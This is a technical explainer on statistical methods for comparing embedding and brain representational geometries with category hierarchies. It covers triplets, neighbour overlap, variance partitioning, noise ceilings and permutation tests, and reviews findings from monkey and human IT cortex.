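Contrasts are in each embedding's own units, so an analyst comparing two embeddings should first divide each one's contrasts by something like the standard deviation of all its distances. Children of unequal size can also distort the result. If one child has two items and another has ten, 45 of the 46 inside pairs come from the larger child. Averaging within each child first gives both children equal weight.

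Even then, the average can hide a difference between the children. If dog and cat were 1 unit apart in the embedding and nothing else changed, the contrast at living things would be 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The mammals would be closer to each other than to the birds on average, as in the tree, but robin and penguin would still be further from each other than from the mammals. Comparing the separated pairs with each child separately would show this difference.

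### Scoring triplets by level

Agreement can be measured with triplets instead of by comparing distances directly. For any three items, the analyst finds the closest pair in the embeddings and in the reference hierarchy, and calls the remaining item in each the odd one out. The score is the share of triplets for which both have the same odd one out, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

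The eight nouns make 56 triplets. In 48 of them, two nouns come from one half and the third from the other. The embedding gets all of these right, since it places any two nouns from different halves further apart than any two from the same half. In the other 8, all three nouns come from the same half, and the embedding gets every one wrong. For dog, cat and robin, for example, the odd one out is robin in the tree but cat in the embedding. The embedding's overall accuracy is 48/56, or 86%, which doesn't show that it fails on every triplet within a half.

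A larger set reduces the problem only slightly. With 96 images split into two equal halves, 108,288 of the 142,880 triplets include images from both halves. If the tree has an odd one out for every triplet, a system that separated the two halves and guessed on the rest would be right 84% of the time.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines the levels. A common kind of triplet has two items from one small category and a third from any other small category. The toy tree has 24 of these, and the embedding gets 16 right, or 67%, even though it recovers none of the small categories. In those 16, the third item comes from the other half of the tree, so the broad division is enough to identify it as the odd one out. A triplet tests the small categories only if the third item comes from the same half as the other two.

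*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) scored image networks against odd-one-out choices from 473 people, separately for each level. Coarse triplets contained images from broadly different categories, fine triplets contained images from a single category, and class-boundary triplets tested whether a network could detect where a category ends. ViT-B, an image classifier, agreed with people on 36% of coarse triplets and 46% of fine ones, so analysts shouldn't assume that a network's agreement always comes from broad categories.

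People agreed with one another on 62% of the coarse triplets, 66% of the fine ones and 89% of the class-boundary ones. A network's accuracies at different levels can therefore be compared only relative to these ceilings.

Unequal tightness doesn't affect triplets inside one category, because all three distances come from that category. Triplets also require no assumption about the scale of the distances. But a triplet counts the same whether the closest pair is slightly closer than the other pairs or much closer. Some triplets also have no answer in the tree. For example, if three breeds of dog are directly under one node, none of them is the odd one out.

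### Comparing nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the matrix and looks at the items closest to each one. For item i, let N_k(i) be the set of its k nearest items. The overlap between systems A and B is:

overlap(i) = |N_k(i) in A ∩ N_k(i) in B| / k

The analyst averages this over all the items. Two unrelated systems with n items would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average.

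The number of neighbours, k, determines which level the measure tests. With k = 1, dog's nearest neighbour is cat in the tree and robin in the embedding. No noun has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, so the overlap is 0%. With k = 3, dog's neighbours in both systems are the three other living things, and the overlap is 100%. With k = 2, both systems have a tie for dog's second neighbour, between robin and penguin in the tree and between cat and penguin in the embedding. The overlap for dog is 50% or 100%, depending on how the analyst breaks the ties.

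A single k can correspond to different levels in different parts of a hierarchy. Ten neighbours may include every member of a small category but only a fraction of a large one. If the reference is a tree, the analyst can set k for each item to one less than the size of the category under study.

Schiekiera and colleagues measured both nearest-neighbour overlap and RSA for their 5,000 nouns. The forced-choice similarities shared 20% of each word's five nearest neighbours with the models' internal vectors, and the free-association similarities shared 18%, both far above the chance level of 0.1%. The two tasks are nearly equal by this measure, but the RSA correlation for forced choice was more than twice that for free association. Most of the advantage of forced choice in RSA must therefore lie in pairs of words that aren't close neighbours. This fits the researchers' explanation that free association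 produces sparse data, in which most pairs of words have few responses in common.

The difference between a neighbour overlap, read as a local score, and an RSA or CKA value, read as a global one, may not show whether two systems agree locally or globally. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined the proposal that neural networks are converging on a common representation of the world. They corrected each similarity measure for the scores that permuted data would produce, since larger networks can get higher scores without being more similar. After the correction, the apparent convergence in global measures largely disappeared, while networks of different kinds still agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on the distances to them.

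*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that moving from neighbour overlap to CKA changes both the scale, from local to global, and what is compared, from relations (which items are close to which) to magnitudes. The paper separates these changes by adding a global measure of relations and versions of the local and global relation measures that take distance into account. In a hierarchy, triplet accuracy at two levels can be compared fairly because only the level changes, but a neighbour overlap of 20% at one level and an RSA score of 0.43 at another give little indication of which level agrees better.

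### Dividing the variance among the levels

Variance partitioning puts several levels into one regression and divides up what they explain. For the eight nouns, one predictor marks pairs in different halves, and another marks pairs in different small categories (mammals, birds, tools and vehicles). The analyst fits three regressions to the embedding distances, one with each predictor alone and one with both. R² is the share of the variance that a regression explains. Then:

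Unique to the broad division = R²(both) − R²(small categories)

Unique to the small categories = R²(both) − R²(broad division)

Shared = R²(broad division) + R²(small categories) − R²(both)

The same calculation on the tree's own distances shows what a perfect match would look like.

| Share of the variance in the distances | Tree | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Broad division alone | 82.1% | 82.1% |
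| Small categories alone | 64.1% | 5.8% |
| Both together | 100% | 86.5% |
| Unique to the broad division | 35.9% | 80.8% |
| Unique to the small categories | 17.9% | 4.5% |
| Shared | 46.2% | 1.3% |

The two predictors share nearly half the variance in the tree, because any pair that crosses between living things and artefacts necessarily also crosses between small categories. If the analyst enters the predictors one at a time, the shared variance is credited to the first. The small categories explain 64.1% of the variance when entered first and 17.9% when entered second. The first figure includes variance that the broad division could also explain, while the second measures only what the small categories add to the broad division. An analyst who suspects that a broad division dominates the score should therefore enter the broad division first.

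The embedding's 4.5% can mislead, because R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship. In the regression with both predictors, the coefficient of the small categories is −0.5, meaning that the embedding puts nouns from different small categories closer together than siblings. This is the reverse of the tree's order, but it still adds to the explained variance. The analyst has to check the coefficients or use non-negative regression, which allows no coefficient below zero. Then the small categories explain nothing beyond what the broad division explains.

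The shared part can be negative. If the embedding's four sibling pairs were 2.5 units apart instead of 2, the small categories would explain none of the variance alone but an additional 19% of it once the broad division was accounted for, so the shared part would be −19%. Statisticians use the term suppression for cases like this, where one predictor becomes useful only after another has accounted for part of the variation.

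### Variance partitioning in published RSA studies

Neuroscientists have used this procedure mostly to compare rival models of a brain region. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* used three model RDMs, including one for the functions of scenes and one for the objects in them, to predict brain RDMs. Three predictors require seven regressions, one for each combination of predictors. The study also reports each model's correlation with the brain after partialling out the other two models. This is residual RSA with rival models in place of categories. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* ran the same seven regressions with RDMs from networks trained on different visual tasks.

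With more predictors, analysts often calculate only the unique parts. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* compared a regression on all nine of its model RDMs with one that omitted two. Those two, which came from people's arrangements of action videos by sociality and transitivity, uniquely explained up to 12.1% of the variance in a visual region. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* instead expressed the shared part as a percentage of everything one predictor explains. By that formula, the broad division shares 56% of its explained variance with the small categories in the noun tree, but less than 2% in the embedding.

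Suppression also occurs in real data. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* found negative shared parts and relied mainly on the unique ones, because the signs are hard to interpret when predictors are strongly correlated. However, *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* warns that suppression can also inflate the unique part by inflating the variance explained by a joint regression, even though that study used non-negative regression.

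### Hierarchical partitioning averages over orders

When there is no reason to prefer one order of entry, an analyst can average over all of them. For p predictors, the share of predictor j is:

share(j) = (1/p!) · Σ [R²(S and j) − R²(S)]

The sum runs over all p! orders of the predictors, and S is the set of predictors that come before j in each order. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the method to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Chevan and Sutherland extended it to other kinds of regression in 1991 and called it hierarchical partitioning. The method is equivalent to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Many orders have the same S, so the analyst only has to fit one regression for each subset of predictors. With ten predictors, that is 1,024 regressions,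 although there are 3,628,800 orders.

The hierarchy in hierarchical partitioning is one of regressions, not categories. According to the documentation of *hier.part*, an R package, it runs from regressions with a single predictor up to the one with all of them. Cutting a tree into levels is a separate step that determines the predictors. Hierarchical regression is a different procedure, in which the analyst compares a regression with a larger one that contains all its predictors.

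The eight nouns have two orders to average. In the tree's own distances, the average share is (82.1 + 35.9)/2 = 59% for the broad division and 41% for the small categories. In the embedding, the shares are 81.4% and 5.1%, respectively. The *hier.part* package calls this averaged share an "independent" contribution, which is easy to confuse with the unique part. In the tree, the broad division's independent contribution is 59% and its unique part is 36%.

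When levels are nested, averaging can credit small categories with variance that is due to the broad ones. Suppose an embedding had only two distances, a short one within the halves and a long one between them. It would contain no information about the small categories, and their coefficient in the joint regression would be zero. But the marker for small categories overlaps with the marker for halves, so it would explain 22% of the variance on its own. Averaging over the two orders would give the small categories 11%.

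Grömping discusses whether a predictor with a zero coefficient should receive a share of the explained variance. It should get none if the aim is prediction, since it adds nothing, but it may deserve a share if the aim is to find causes, because it could act on the outcome through the other predictors. Averaging over the orders in which predictors enter the model is a precaution against not knowing which causal structure is right. Grömping compares this averaging with Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition, which weights the orders so that a predictor with a zero coefficient always gets zero.

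A category tree has no such uncertainty, because the way it nests its categories determines how the levels overlap. Entering the levels from the root down gives the small categories 0% in the two-distance embedding and 17.9% in the tree itself.

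## When does a low within-category correlation show a real mismatch?

Two sets of distances can match perfectly within a category, apart from measurement noise, and still have a low correlation there. Leaving out the pairs that cross a broad division removes much of the real variation in the distances but not the noise. To tell whether a low correlation reflects a real mismatch, the analyst has to know the highest correlation possible given the remaining variation and noise.

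### How noise lowers the correlation

Suppose the measured distances of a pair are x = t + e in one system and y = u + f in the other, where t and u are the true distances and e and f are noise. If the noise is unrelated to the true distances and to the noise in the other system, it adds to the variance of each list but adds nothing to their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviations gives the attenuation formula:

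r(x, y) = r(t, u) · √(Rₓ · R_y)

R = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

R is the reliability of a set of measurements. It is 1 when there is no noise and 0 when there is nothing else.

Suppose two systems have identical true distances, so r(t, u) = 1. The broad division contributes a variance of 4 (half the pairs cross it, and their distances are 4 units larger on average), and differences among pairs of the same kind contribute a variance of 1. Each RDM also has noise with a variance of 1. Over all pairs, the true variance is 5, so the reliability is 5/6. Within categories, the true variance is only 1, so the reliability is 1/2.

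| Pairs | True variance | Noise variance | Reliability | r with noise in both RDMs | r with noise in one RDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Within categories | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

If both RDMs are equally noisy, the expected correlation equals their reliability. The last column is for a deterministic embedding compared with noisy human data. The embedding's reliability is 1, so the expected correlation is the square root of the human data's reliability.

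A real mismatch can produce the same within-category correlation as noise. It would also be 0.50 if neither RDM had any noise but their true distances correlated at only 0.5 inside the categories. The correlation over all pairs would then be (4 + 0.5)/5, or 0.90, compared with 0.83 for the noisy systems whose true distances match perfectly. The overall score is higher for the pair with the real mismatch, so it can't be used to tell a mismatch from noise.

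Categories also differ in how much their members vary. With the same noise level in both RDMs, a category with a true variance of 0.25 would have an expected correlation of 0.20, and one with a true variance of 4 would have 0.80. A network may therefore seem to match people better on animals than on tools only because the animals in the set are more diverse.

The example assumes equal noise for every pair, which real data may not have. If noise changes a distance d by e, the squared distance changes by 2de + e², so squared distances are noisier for pairs that are far apart. This would reduce the advantage of the crossing pairs. An analyst should therefore estimate reliability at each level from the data.

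Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse its sign on average. It also can't explain a low correlation between a fixed embedding and a fixed tree, because measuring either one again would give the same distances. The correlation of −0.5 inside each half of the eight-noun example therefore reflects a real disagreement between those two matrices, though it might not recur with other nouns or with a network trained from different starting weights.

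### A noise ceiling for each level

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any model could reach, given the reliability of the data. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it from the differences between people. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone's RDMs. This estimate is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average, which gives an estimate that is too low because an average over a limited number of people is itself noisy.

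In the example above, suppose four people each supply an RDM with independent noise of variance 1. Over all pairs, the bounds on the ceiling would be 0.88 and 0.94, and the true ceiling would be 0.91. Within categories, the bounds would be 0.61 and 0.79, and the true ceiling would be 0.71. The within-category ceiling is lower, and the wider bounds make it harder to locate. With sixteen people, the within-category bounds would narrow to 0.68 and 0.73.

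A model that scores 0.65 within categories is close to the within-category ceiling, the best score the data allow, although it would look poor against the overall ceiling of 0.91. The analyst should therefore compute both bounds from the same pairs as the score, separately for each category or level.

Mur and colleagues measured agreement among their sixteen judges by correlating the judgments of each of the 120 pairs of people, first over the full set of images and then within subsets such as faces and bodies. People agreed substantially in most of the subsets. In a subset without such agreement, a low correlation between human judgments and a model would be weak evidence of a real mismatch.

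Some analysts divide a score by its ceiling, which undoes the attenuation if the reliability is known. With noise in one RDM and a ceiling of 0.71, an observed within-category correlation of 0.50 becomes about 0.7. The correction is unstable when the ceiling is low. An observed correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.1 and 1.0 with a ceiling of 0.05, and a small sample of people can't distinguish those ceilings.

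Nili and colleagues conclude that we need a better model if the current one falls short of the noise ceiling, and better data if the ceiling is far below 1. Both can be true within a category. If a model scores 0.2 and the ceiling's lower bound is 0.61, noise in the human data is unlikely to explain the gap, though the choice of items might.

### Shuffling all labels or only those within a category

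To test whether a correlation could have arisen by chance, an analyst can shuffle the item labels of one RDM and recompute the score, usually thousands of times. Each shuffle reorders the rows and columns in the same way, so the distances stay the same but belong to different items. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose score is at least as high as the original score.

Shuffling all the labels tests the null hypothesis that the two RDMs are unrelated. A shared broad division is enough to reject it. With eight nouns, we can check every shuffle. There are 40,320, but many produce the same tree because, for example, swapping dog and cat changes nothing. The shuffles produce 315 different trees, all equally often. Only nine of these keep living things in one half and artefacts in the other. Those nine score at least 0.73, and the others score at most 0.46. The embedding's p-value is therefore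 9/315, or 0.029, which is below the usual 5% threshold even though the embedding gets every sibling pair wrong.

A restricted shuffle exchanges labels only within categories. Dog can swap with robin but not with hammer, so every shuffle preserves the broad division, and the real labels can score unusually high only if the embeddings and the hierarchy agree within the categories. For the eight nouns, the 576 restricted shuffles produce the nine trees that keep the division. All nine score at least as high as the actual tree, so p = 1 and the test gives no evidence of agreement below the broad division.

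The test doesn't show that the embedding systematically reverses the tree either, because four of the nine trees share the lowest possible score. With so few items, a non-significant result is uninformative because the test couldn't have detected even perfect agreement. An embedding that matched the tree exactly would rank first of nine, with a p-value of 1/9, or 0.11.

Nili and colleagues calculate that a full shuffle needs at least seven items, since six can be arranged in only 720 ways, and their software requires twenty. If the reference tree has many tied distances, its symmetries make most of those arrangements duplicates. An analyst should count the distinct trees before relying on the p-value.

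Other fields use restricted shuffles for the same reason. Ecologists compare two distance matrices with a shuffling test called the Mantel test, and the R package vegan has an option to shuffle items only within given groups. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* compared languages by how their grammar handles the future and by their speakers' savings. Related languages may resemble each other in both respects, so one of its tests shuffled only within language families.

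Population geneticists face a similar problem when they test whether genetic distance increases with geographic distance, because separate clusters of populations can make the two appear related. The Molecular Ecologist's *Isolating isolation by distance* (2012) reports a proposal by Meirmans to run the test within each cluster, with the warning that dividing the data reduces statistical power. Testing embeddings within categories has the same drawback. Before interpreting a nonsignificant within-category correlation as a mismatch, the analyst can simulate data in which the embeddings and the hierarchy agree up to the noise ceiling and see how often the test detects that agreement.

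When the reference is a tree, pairs that cross categories usually have tied distances, so a shuffle restricted to items within each category doesn't affect them. If the reference is a second measured RDM, the pairs that cross categories may also contain finer relations. Agreement on those relations could lead to rejecting the restricted null hypothesis even if the within-category pairs showed no agreement. To test only the within-category pairs, the analyst has to compute the score from those pairs as well as restrict the shuffle.

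### Why thousands of pairs are not thousands of observations

An RDM of 96 images has 4,560 distances, but each image contributes to 95 of them, so one unusual image or one poor measurement can change all 95 together. The standard significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, and Mur and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't hold for RDMs. If all 4,560 distances were treated as independent, a correlation of about 0.03 would count as significant. Shuffling the image labels avoids the assumption because it moves all of an image's distances together.

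However, a shuffling test doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of items. Analysts estimate this with a bootstrap over items. From a category of 48 nouns, they draw 48 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They build both RDMs from the drawn nouns, recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results estimates how much the score would vary with other nouns of the same kind. A noun drawn twice forms a pair with itself, at distance zero in both systems, so *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) excludes such pairs.

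They showed what can go wrong without this step by simulating two models that predicted brain responses equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then drawing a smaller set of stimuli for each simulated experiment. By chance, one model would do slightly better on the stimuli drawn. Tests that accounted only for variation between people treated this as a real difference, and did so more often with more people, because the extra data made the estimate of the chance advantage more precise. The false positive rate reached 60% with 40 people, but stayed below the intended 5% when the bootstrap also resampled the stimuli.

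Resampling people and items at the same time counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining the variance from three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2 · (variance over people + variance over items) − variance over both

In another of their simulations, the bootstrap over items estimated the variation accurately with 40 or more items and overestimated it with fewer. Many categories in a stimulus set have fewer than 40 members, so their bootstrap intervals may be too wide. This makes it harder to establish a difference between models, but it also reduces the risk of reporting one that isn't real.

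The bootstrap treats the items as a random sample from a larger population. A list of nouns that a researcher picked because they seemed typical isn't strictly a random sample. In some studies, there is no larger population. The later version of *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the example of a study of finger movements, which had no other fingers to generalize to.

The same paper describes beating chance as a low bar. RDM correlations tend to be positive even between very different representations, because physically similar stimuli tend to be similar in all of them (the influence that Cui and colleagues tried to remove). A significant within-category correlation can therefore be as hard to interpret as a low one. The paper recommends comparing each model with other models and with the noise ceiling.

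### Ties and Kendall's τ-a

The usual rank correlations favor trees with tied distances. Suppose a detailed reference puts eight distances in the order 1 to 8, and a noisy measurement ranks them 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 8, 6, 7. A coarse reference predicts only that the first four are smaller than the last four. The detailed reference orders most pairs within each group correctly, but its Spearman correlation with the measurement is 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the coarse one. Spearman's coefficient divides by the spread of the reference's ranks, so it penalizes a reference for ordering pairs wrongly but not for leaving them tied.

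Kendall's τ-a takes every two distances in an RDM and checks whether both systems put them in the same order. With m distances:

τ-a = (comparisons in the same order − comparisons in opposite orders) / [m(m − 1)/2]

In τ-a, a tie adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. The example has 28 comparisons. The coarse reference gets 16 right and leaves 12 tied, for a score of 0.57. The detailed one gets 24 right and 4 wrong, for a score of 0.71. Replacing ties with detailed predictions improves τ-a whenever more of those predictions are right than wrong.

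Nili and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated brain data. Two category-based RDMs scored significantly higher on Spearman correlation than the true RDM, which had generated the data. The true RDM ranked first on τ-a and was the only one to reach the noise ceiling. An analyst who ranks models by Spearman correlation could conclude that a representation contains only broad categories when it also has finer structure.

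A drawback of τ-a is that its maximum is below 1 when the reference has ties. For the noun tree, the maximum is 0.59. Among the six pairs inside living things, only 8 of the 15 comparisons are untied, so the maximum is 0.53. Two embeddings scored against the same category can be compared directly, but values from categories with different numbers of ties can't. τ-a is also slow to compute, because comparing 4,560 distances with one another takes over ten million comparisons. Schütt and colleagues propose a faster alternative, ρ-a.

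### When the reference is at fault

A hierarchy can lower a within-category correlation even if the embedding is accurate and the data have no noise. WordNet's links, for example, stand for unequal steps in meaning. If real differences in meaning and these irregularities contributed equally to the variance of tree distances within a category, a perfect embedding would correlate with those distances at only 0.71. Using ranks doesn't solve the problem, because two links that are small steps in meaning can still form a longer path than one link that is a large step.

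Repeated measurement can't reveal how poorly a tree represents meaning, because the tree gives the same distances every time and so has a reliability of 1. Estimating the ceiling for a tree requires comparing it with something else, such as human similarity judgments of the same items or a second taxonomy. If people's judgments also correlate weakly with the tree inside a category, the embedding's low score may be due to a problem with the tree.

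A flat category has no finer structure to match. If twenty vehicles sit directly under one node, all 190 pairs have the same ancestor height, so the correlation is undefined. Software may return an error here, and replacing it with zero would make the embeddings appear to fail even though the hierarchy doesn't predict which vehicles are more similar.

Almost flat categories are easier to misread because their correlation can be calculated. Suppose two of the twenty vehicles share a small category of their own and the other eighteen don't. The tree then implies only that these two are closer than the rest. Even if the embedding makes them its closest pair, three standard deviations below the average distance, the Pearson correlation will be about 0.22. The score is low without any error in the embedding, because only one pair in 190 has a different distance in the tree, while the embedding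 also distinguishes among the other 189, which the tree doesn't rank.

The number of distinct tree distances in a category, and the number of pairs at each distance, show how much variation the embeddings could match. For a sparse category like this one, checking the predicted pair directly is more informative than computing a correlation.

### What fitting a model does to the ranking

Researchers often adjust a network's embeddings before comparing them with human judgments. In linear probing, they multiply the embeddings by a matrix of weights fitted to those judgments, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. This might help when a broad contrast hides finer ones, but it also makes different networks harder to tell apart.

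Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a model-recovery study to measure how much harder fitting makes it to identify the network that generated a set of choices. They used THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects, for which people had picked the odd one out in millions of triplets. They fitted each of 20 image networks to 4.5 million human choices, then used each fitted network to generate artificial choices about as inconsistent as people's. For each set of artificial choices, they fitted the original, unfitted versions of all 20 networks and tested them on images left out of the fitting. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best.

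With a few thousand triplets for fitting, it did so less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The rate was still below 50% with 100,000 triplets and below 80% with 4.2 million. In a set of 30 networks, the rate levelled off near 70%. The mistakes were systematic, with a version of OpenAI's CLIP often scoring best on choices that another network had generated. Giving every network the same number of fitted weights didn't help.

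Part of the explanation is that fitting moved all the networks towards the same human-like geometry, and those that had to change most were among the hardest to identify. Fitting also affected how the networks ranked at predicting real human choices. Before fitting, the image classifier ViT-L/16 predicted 53.7% of the choices and the CLIP network 47.8%. After fitting, they predicted 59.3% and 59.6%, and the difference was no longer significant. Stricter methods with fewer weights identified the right network more often but predicted people's choices less well.

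Avitan and Golan tested random triplets from the whole collection, so their figures don't measure recovery inside categories. Recovery could well be worse there, because random triplets contain little direct evidence about fine-grained relations. If the images were split evenly into 20 categories, only about one triplet in 400 would have all three images from the same category, or about 10,500 of 4.2 million triplets across all 20 categories. But triplets that cross categories can still constrain the fit, and networks may differ more inside categories than between them, so we can't infer a recovery rate from these counts.

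A small lead in fitted within-category accuracy is therefore weak evidence that one network's fine structure is closer to people's. The fitted score shows that a linear transformation can extract the relevant distinctions from the embedding, while the unfitted score shows how far the embedding's own distances already reflect them. Researchers can check whether a ranking is trustworthy by repeating the recovery test with only within-category triplets and the amount of data they have. Avitan and Golan also suggest choosing stimuli on which the models disagree. Within a category, these would be triplets for which the candidate networks pick different odd ones out.

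## What did studies of human and monkey brains find inside the broad categories?

Neuroscientists have looked for agreement below the animate-inanimate division mainly in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level visual region in primates. They found it in some categories but not others. For example, images of people have similar arrangements in human and monkey IT, but there is no sign that the two species agree on which human faces resemble each other.

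### Category clusters in monkey IT

In *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population*, Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007) recorded 674 IT cells in two macaques while the animals looked at 1,084 pictures of objects. The monkeys had not been trained to sort pictures. Each picture produced a pattern of 674 responses, and the researchers compared the patterns by correlation distance.

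A clustering program then joined the closest pictures, and then the closest groups, until one tree contained them all. The program had no information about categories, but the top split of its tree separated animate from inanimate objects. The animate branch divided into faces, bodies and hands. The faces divided into primate and nonprimate, and the primate faces into human and monkey. The bodies of humans, birds and four-limbed animals formed one group, and fish, reptiles and insects formed another.

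To test these groupings formally, Kiani and colleagues listed 23 everyday categories and found the branch that best matched each one:

score = ½ · (share of the category's members on the branch + share of the branch's pictures that belong to the category)

A perfect branch scores 1. Chance is just above 0.5, because a branch that holds one tool and nothing else already has the maximum second share. A match counted only if the score was well above chance and the branch held more than half of the category's members.

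Eight of the 11 animate categories passed, including human faces at 0.98 and hands at 0.96. Of the 12 inanimate categories, only cars passed, at 0.85. The best branch for common tools held three of the 27 tools, and the best branch for kitchen utensils held all 19 utensils along with hundreds of other pictures.

The tree therefore matches a human taxonomy at the top and through much of the animate half, but hardly matches it in the inanimate half. Kiani and colleagues suggest that categories such as furniture don't matter to monkeys, even though the two monkeys in the study had lived in human homes and zoos and had probably seen many such objects. If so, a human taxonomy may be a poor reference for the inanimate pictures.

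### The same images in monkeys and humans

A branch containing all the human faces shows that they form a group, but not whether the distances between those faces are right. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) tested such distances by comparing the monkey recordings with human brain responses to 92 of the same images. They scanned four people with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and built an RDM from the 316 IT voxels that responded most strongly to the images.

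Human inferior temporal (IT) cortex had the same main clusters as monkey IT, with animate objects apart from inanimate ones and faces apart from bodies. Pairs of one animate and one inanimate object were on average 36 percentile points further apart than pairs from the same category. In early visual cortex, which processes simpler features such as edges, the difference was at most 7 points.

The human and monkey distances correlated at 0.49 over all pairs of images. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recomputed the correlation for each kind of pair and got 0.51 within animates, 0.20 within inanimates and 0.19 for pairs with one of each. All three were significant when they shuffled the image labels. The animate-inanimate division can't produce any of these three correlations, so the human and monkey distances must share other structure too.

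However, the correlation of 0.51 could depend on the division between faces and bodies. The animate images consisted of 24 faces and 24 bodies or body parts, so 576 of the 1,128 animate pairs match a face with a body. The results for faces show how much a division within a category can contribute. The correlation was 0.31 over all 24 faces, but −0.05 among the 12 human faces and 0.12 among the 12 animal faces, and neither of these two was significant. The agreement over all faces must come mainly from the contrast between human and animal faces, or from one group being more tightly clustered than the other in both human and monkey brains.

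The correlation was 0.53 among human bodies but 0.12, again not significant, among animal bodies. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that the human set mixed whole bodies with body parts, whereas all 12 animal bodies were whole and nine belonged to four-limbed animals. The higher correlation could therefore reflect a further division between whole bodies and body parts.

The three sets without a significant correlation had only 12 images each, or 66 pairs. Judging from the reported p-values, a correlation in a set of this size has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.2. The species may also differ in how they represent faces. Human faces were further apart from one another in human IT than in monkey IT. Monkey and ape faces showed the opposite tendency, though it wasn't significant.

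Early visual cortex barely separated animate from inanimate objects, but its distances still correlated with those in human IT at 0.38. The correlation was positive for pairs of objects within each category and for pairs across the two. A moderate RSA score can thus come almost entirely from finer relations, which here probably reflect similar shapes.

### Human IT and human judgments

Mur and colleagues compared distances in human IT with people's judgments of similarity. Sixteen people judged the 92 images plus four that lacked enough monkey data. They dragged the images around a circular area on a screen, placing similar objects close together. They arranged all 96 first and then smaller sets, which a program chose to improve its least certain distance estimates. After an hour, each person had supplied a distance for all 4,560 pairs. The IT distances came from the four people scanned for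 the earlier study, who were not among the sixteen.

The table shows the results beside those of Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The comparison between species uses Pearson correlations, and the comparison with judgments uses Spearman correlations.

| Pairs | Human IT and monkey IT | Human IT and judgments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| Within animates | 0.51 | 0.34 |
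| Within inanimates | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Within humans (faces and bodies) | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Within faces (human and animal) | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Within natural objects | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Within human faces | −0.05, not significant | not significant |
| Within animal faces | 0.12, not significant | not significant |
| Within animal bodies | 0.12, not significant | not significant |

The overall correlation between IT and judgments is 0.39, higher than in any of the three groups of pairs that make it up (−0.16, 0.34 and 0.19). It is higher because pairs that cross the broad division are further apart on average in both RDMs. Among the crossing pairs, those further apart in IT tended to be closer together in the judgments (−0.16). Mur and colleagues tested only for positive correlations, but their p-value of 0.9975 means that nearly all shuffles gave a higher correlation, so this reversal is unlikely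 to be due to chance.

IT and the judgments agreed significantly within most of the categories, including human bodies and artificial objects. Nearly all the judges reported sorting the images by category, and most said they also used shape and color, particularly within a category. These reports fit Mur and colleagues' view that the match within categories is probably based on visual similarity.

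The same three sets have no significant match in either comparison. Both use the same human IT data, so the IT distances within these small sets may have been too noisy to match anything.

Mur and colleagues didn't correct their correlations for noise, because each judge took part in only one session and they couldn't measure how repeatable the judgments were. But we can make a rough estimate from the agreement between individuals. The RDMs of two scanned people correlated at 0.28 on average, and those of two judges at 0.32. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n people whose data correlate at r:

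R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

This is 0.61 for the average of four scanned people and 0.88 for the average of sixteen judges. If all differences between people count as noise, the attenuation formula gives a maximum correlation of √(0.61 · 0.88), or about 0.73. The observed correlation of 0.39 is well below that, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap over all pairs. The same calculation can't be done for human faces because it requires the agreement between scanned people on those 66 pairs, and the study reports agreement within categories only for the judges.

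### What remained after removing the categories

Mur and colleagues fitted a category model to each RDM. The model had one predictor for each of four divisions: animate and inanimate, face and body, human and non-human, and natural and artificial. It also had predictors for unequal tightness. It explained 59% of the variance in the judgments and 39% of the variance in human IT.

The rest of the variance in each RDM is a mixture of finer structure and noise, so the lower figure for IT could mean either that IT has more fine structure or that the scans were noisier. To compare the individual divisions fairly, Mur and colleagues added noise to the judgments until the model explained 0.39 there too. They treated each image as a point in a space with very many dimensions, where a random displacement is almost at right angles to the line between any two points. By Pythagoras' theorem, the noisy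 distance is then:

d′ᵢⱼ = √(dᵢⱼ² + eᵢ² + eⱼ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the original distance between images i and j, and eᵢ and eⱼ are the lengths of their displacements.

They then calculated each division's share of the variance the model explained. The human/non-human and natural/artificial divisions had significantly larger shares in the judgments, and the animate/inanimate and face/body divisions had significantly larger shares in IT. But a larger share for some divisions leaves less for the others, so the animate/inanimate and face/body shares may be smaller in the judgments only because of the extra divisions there.

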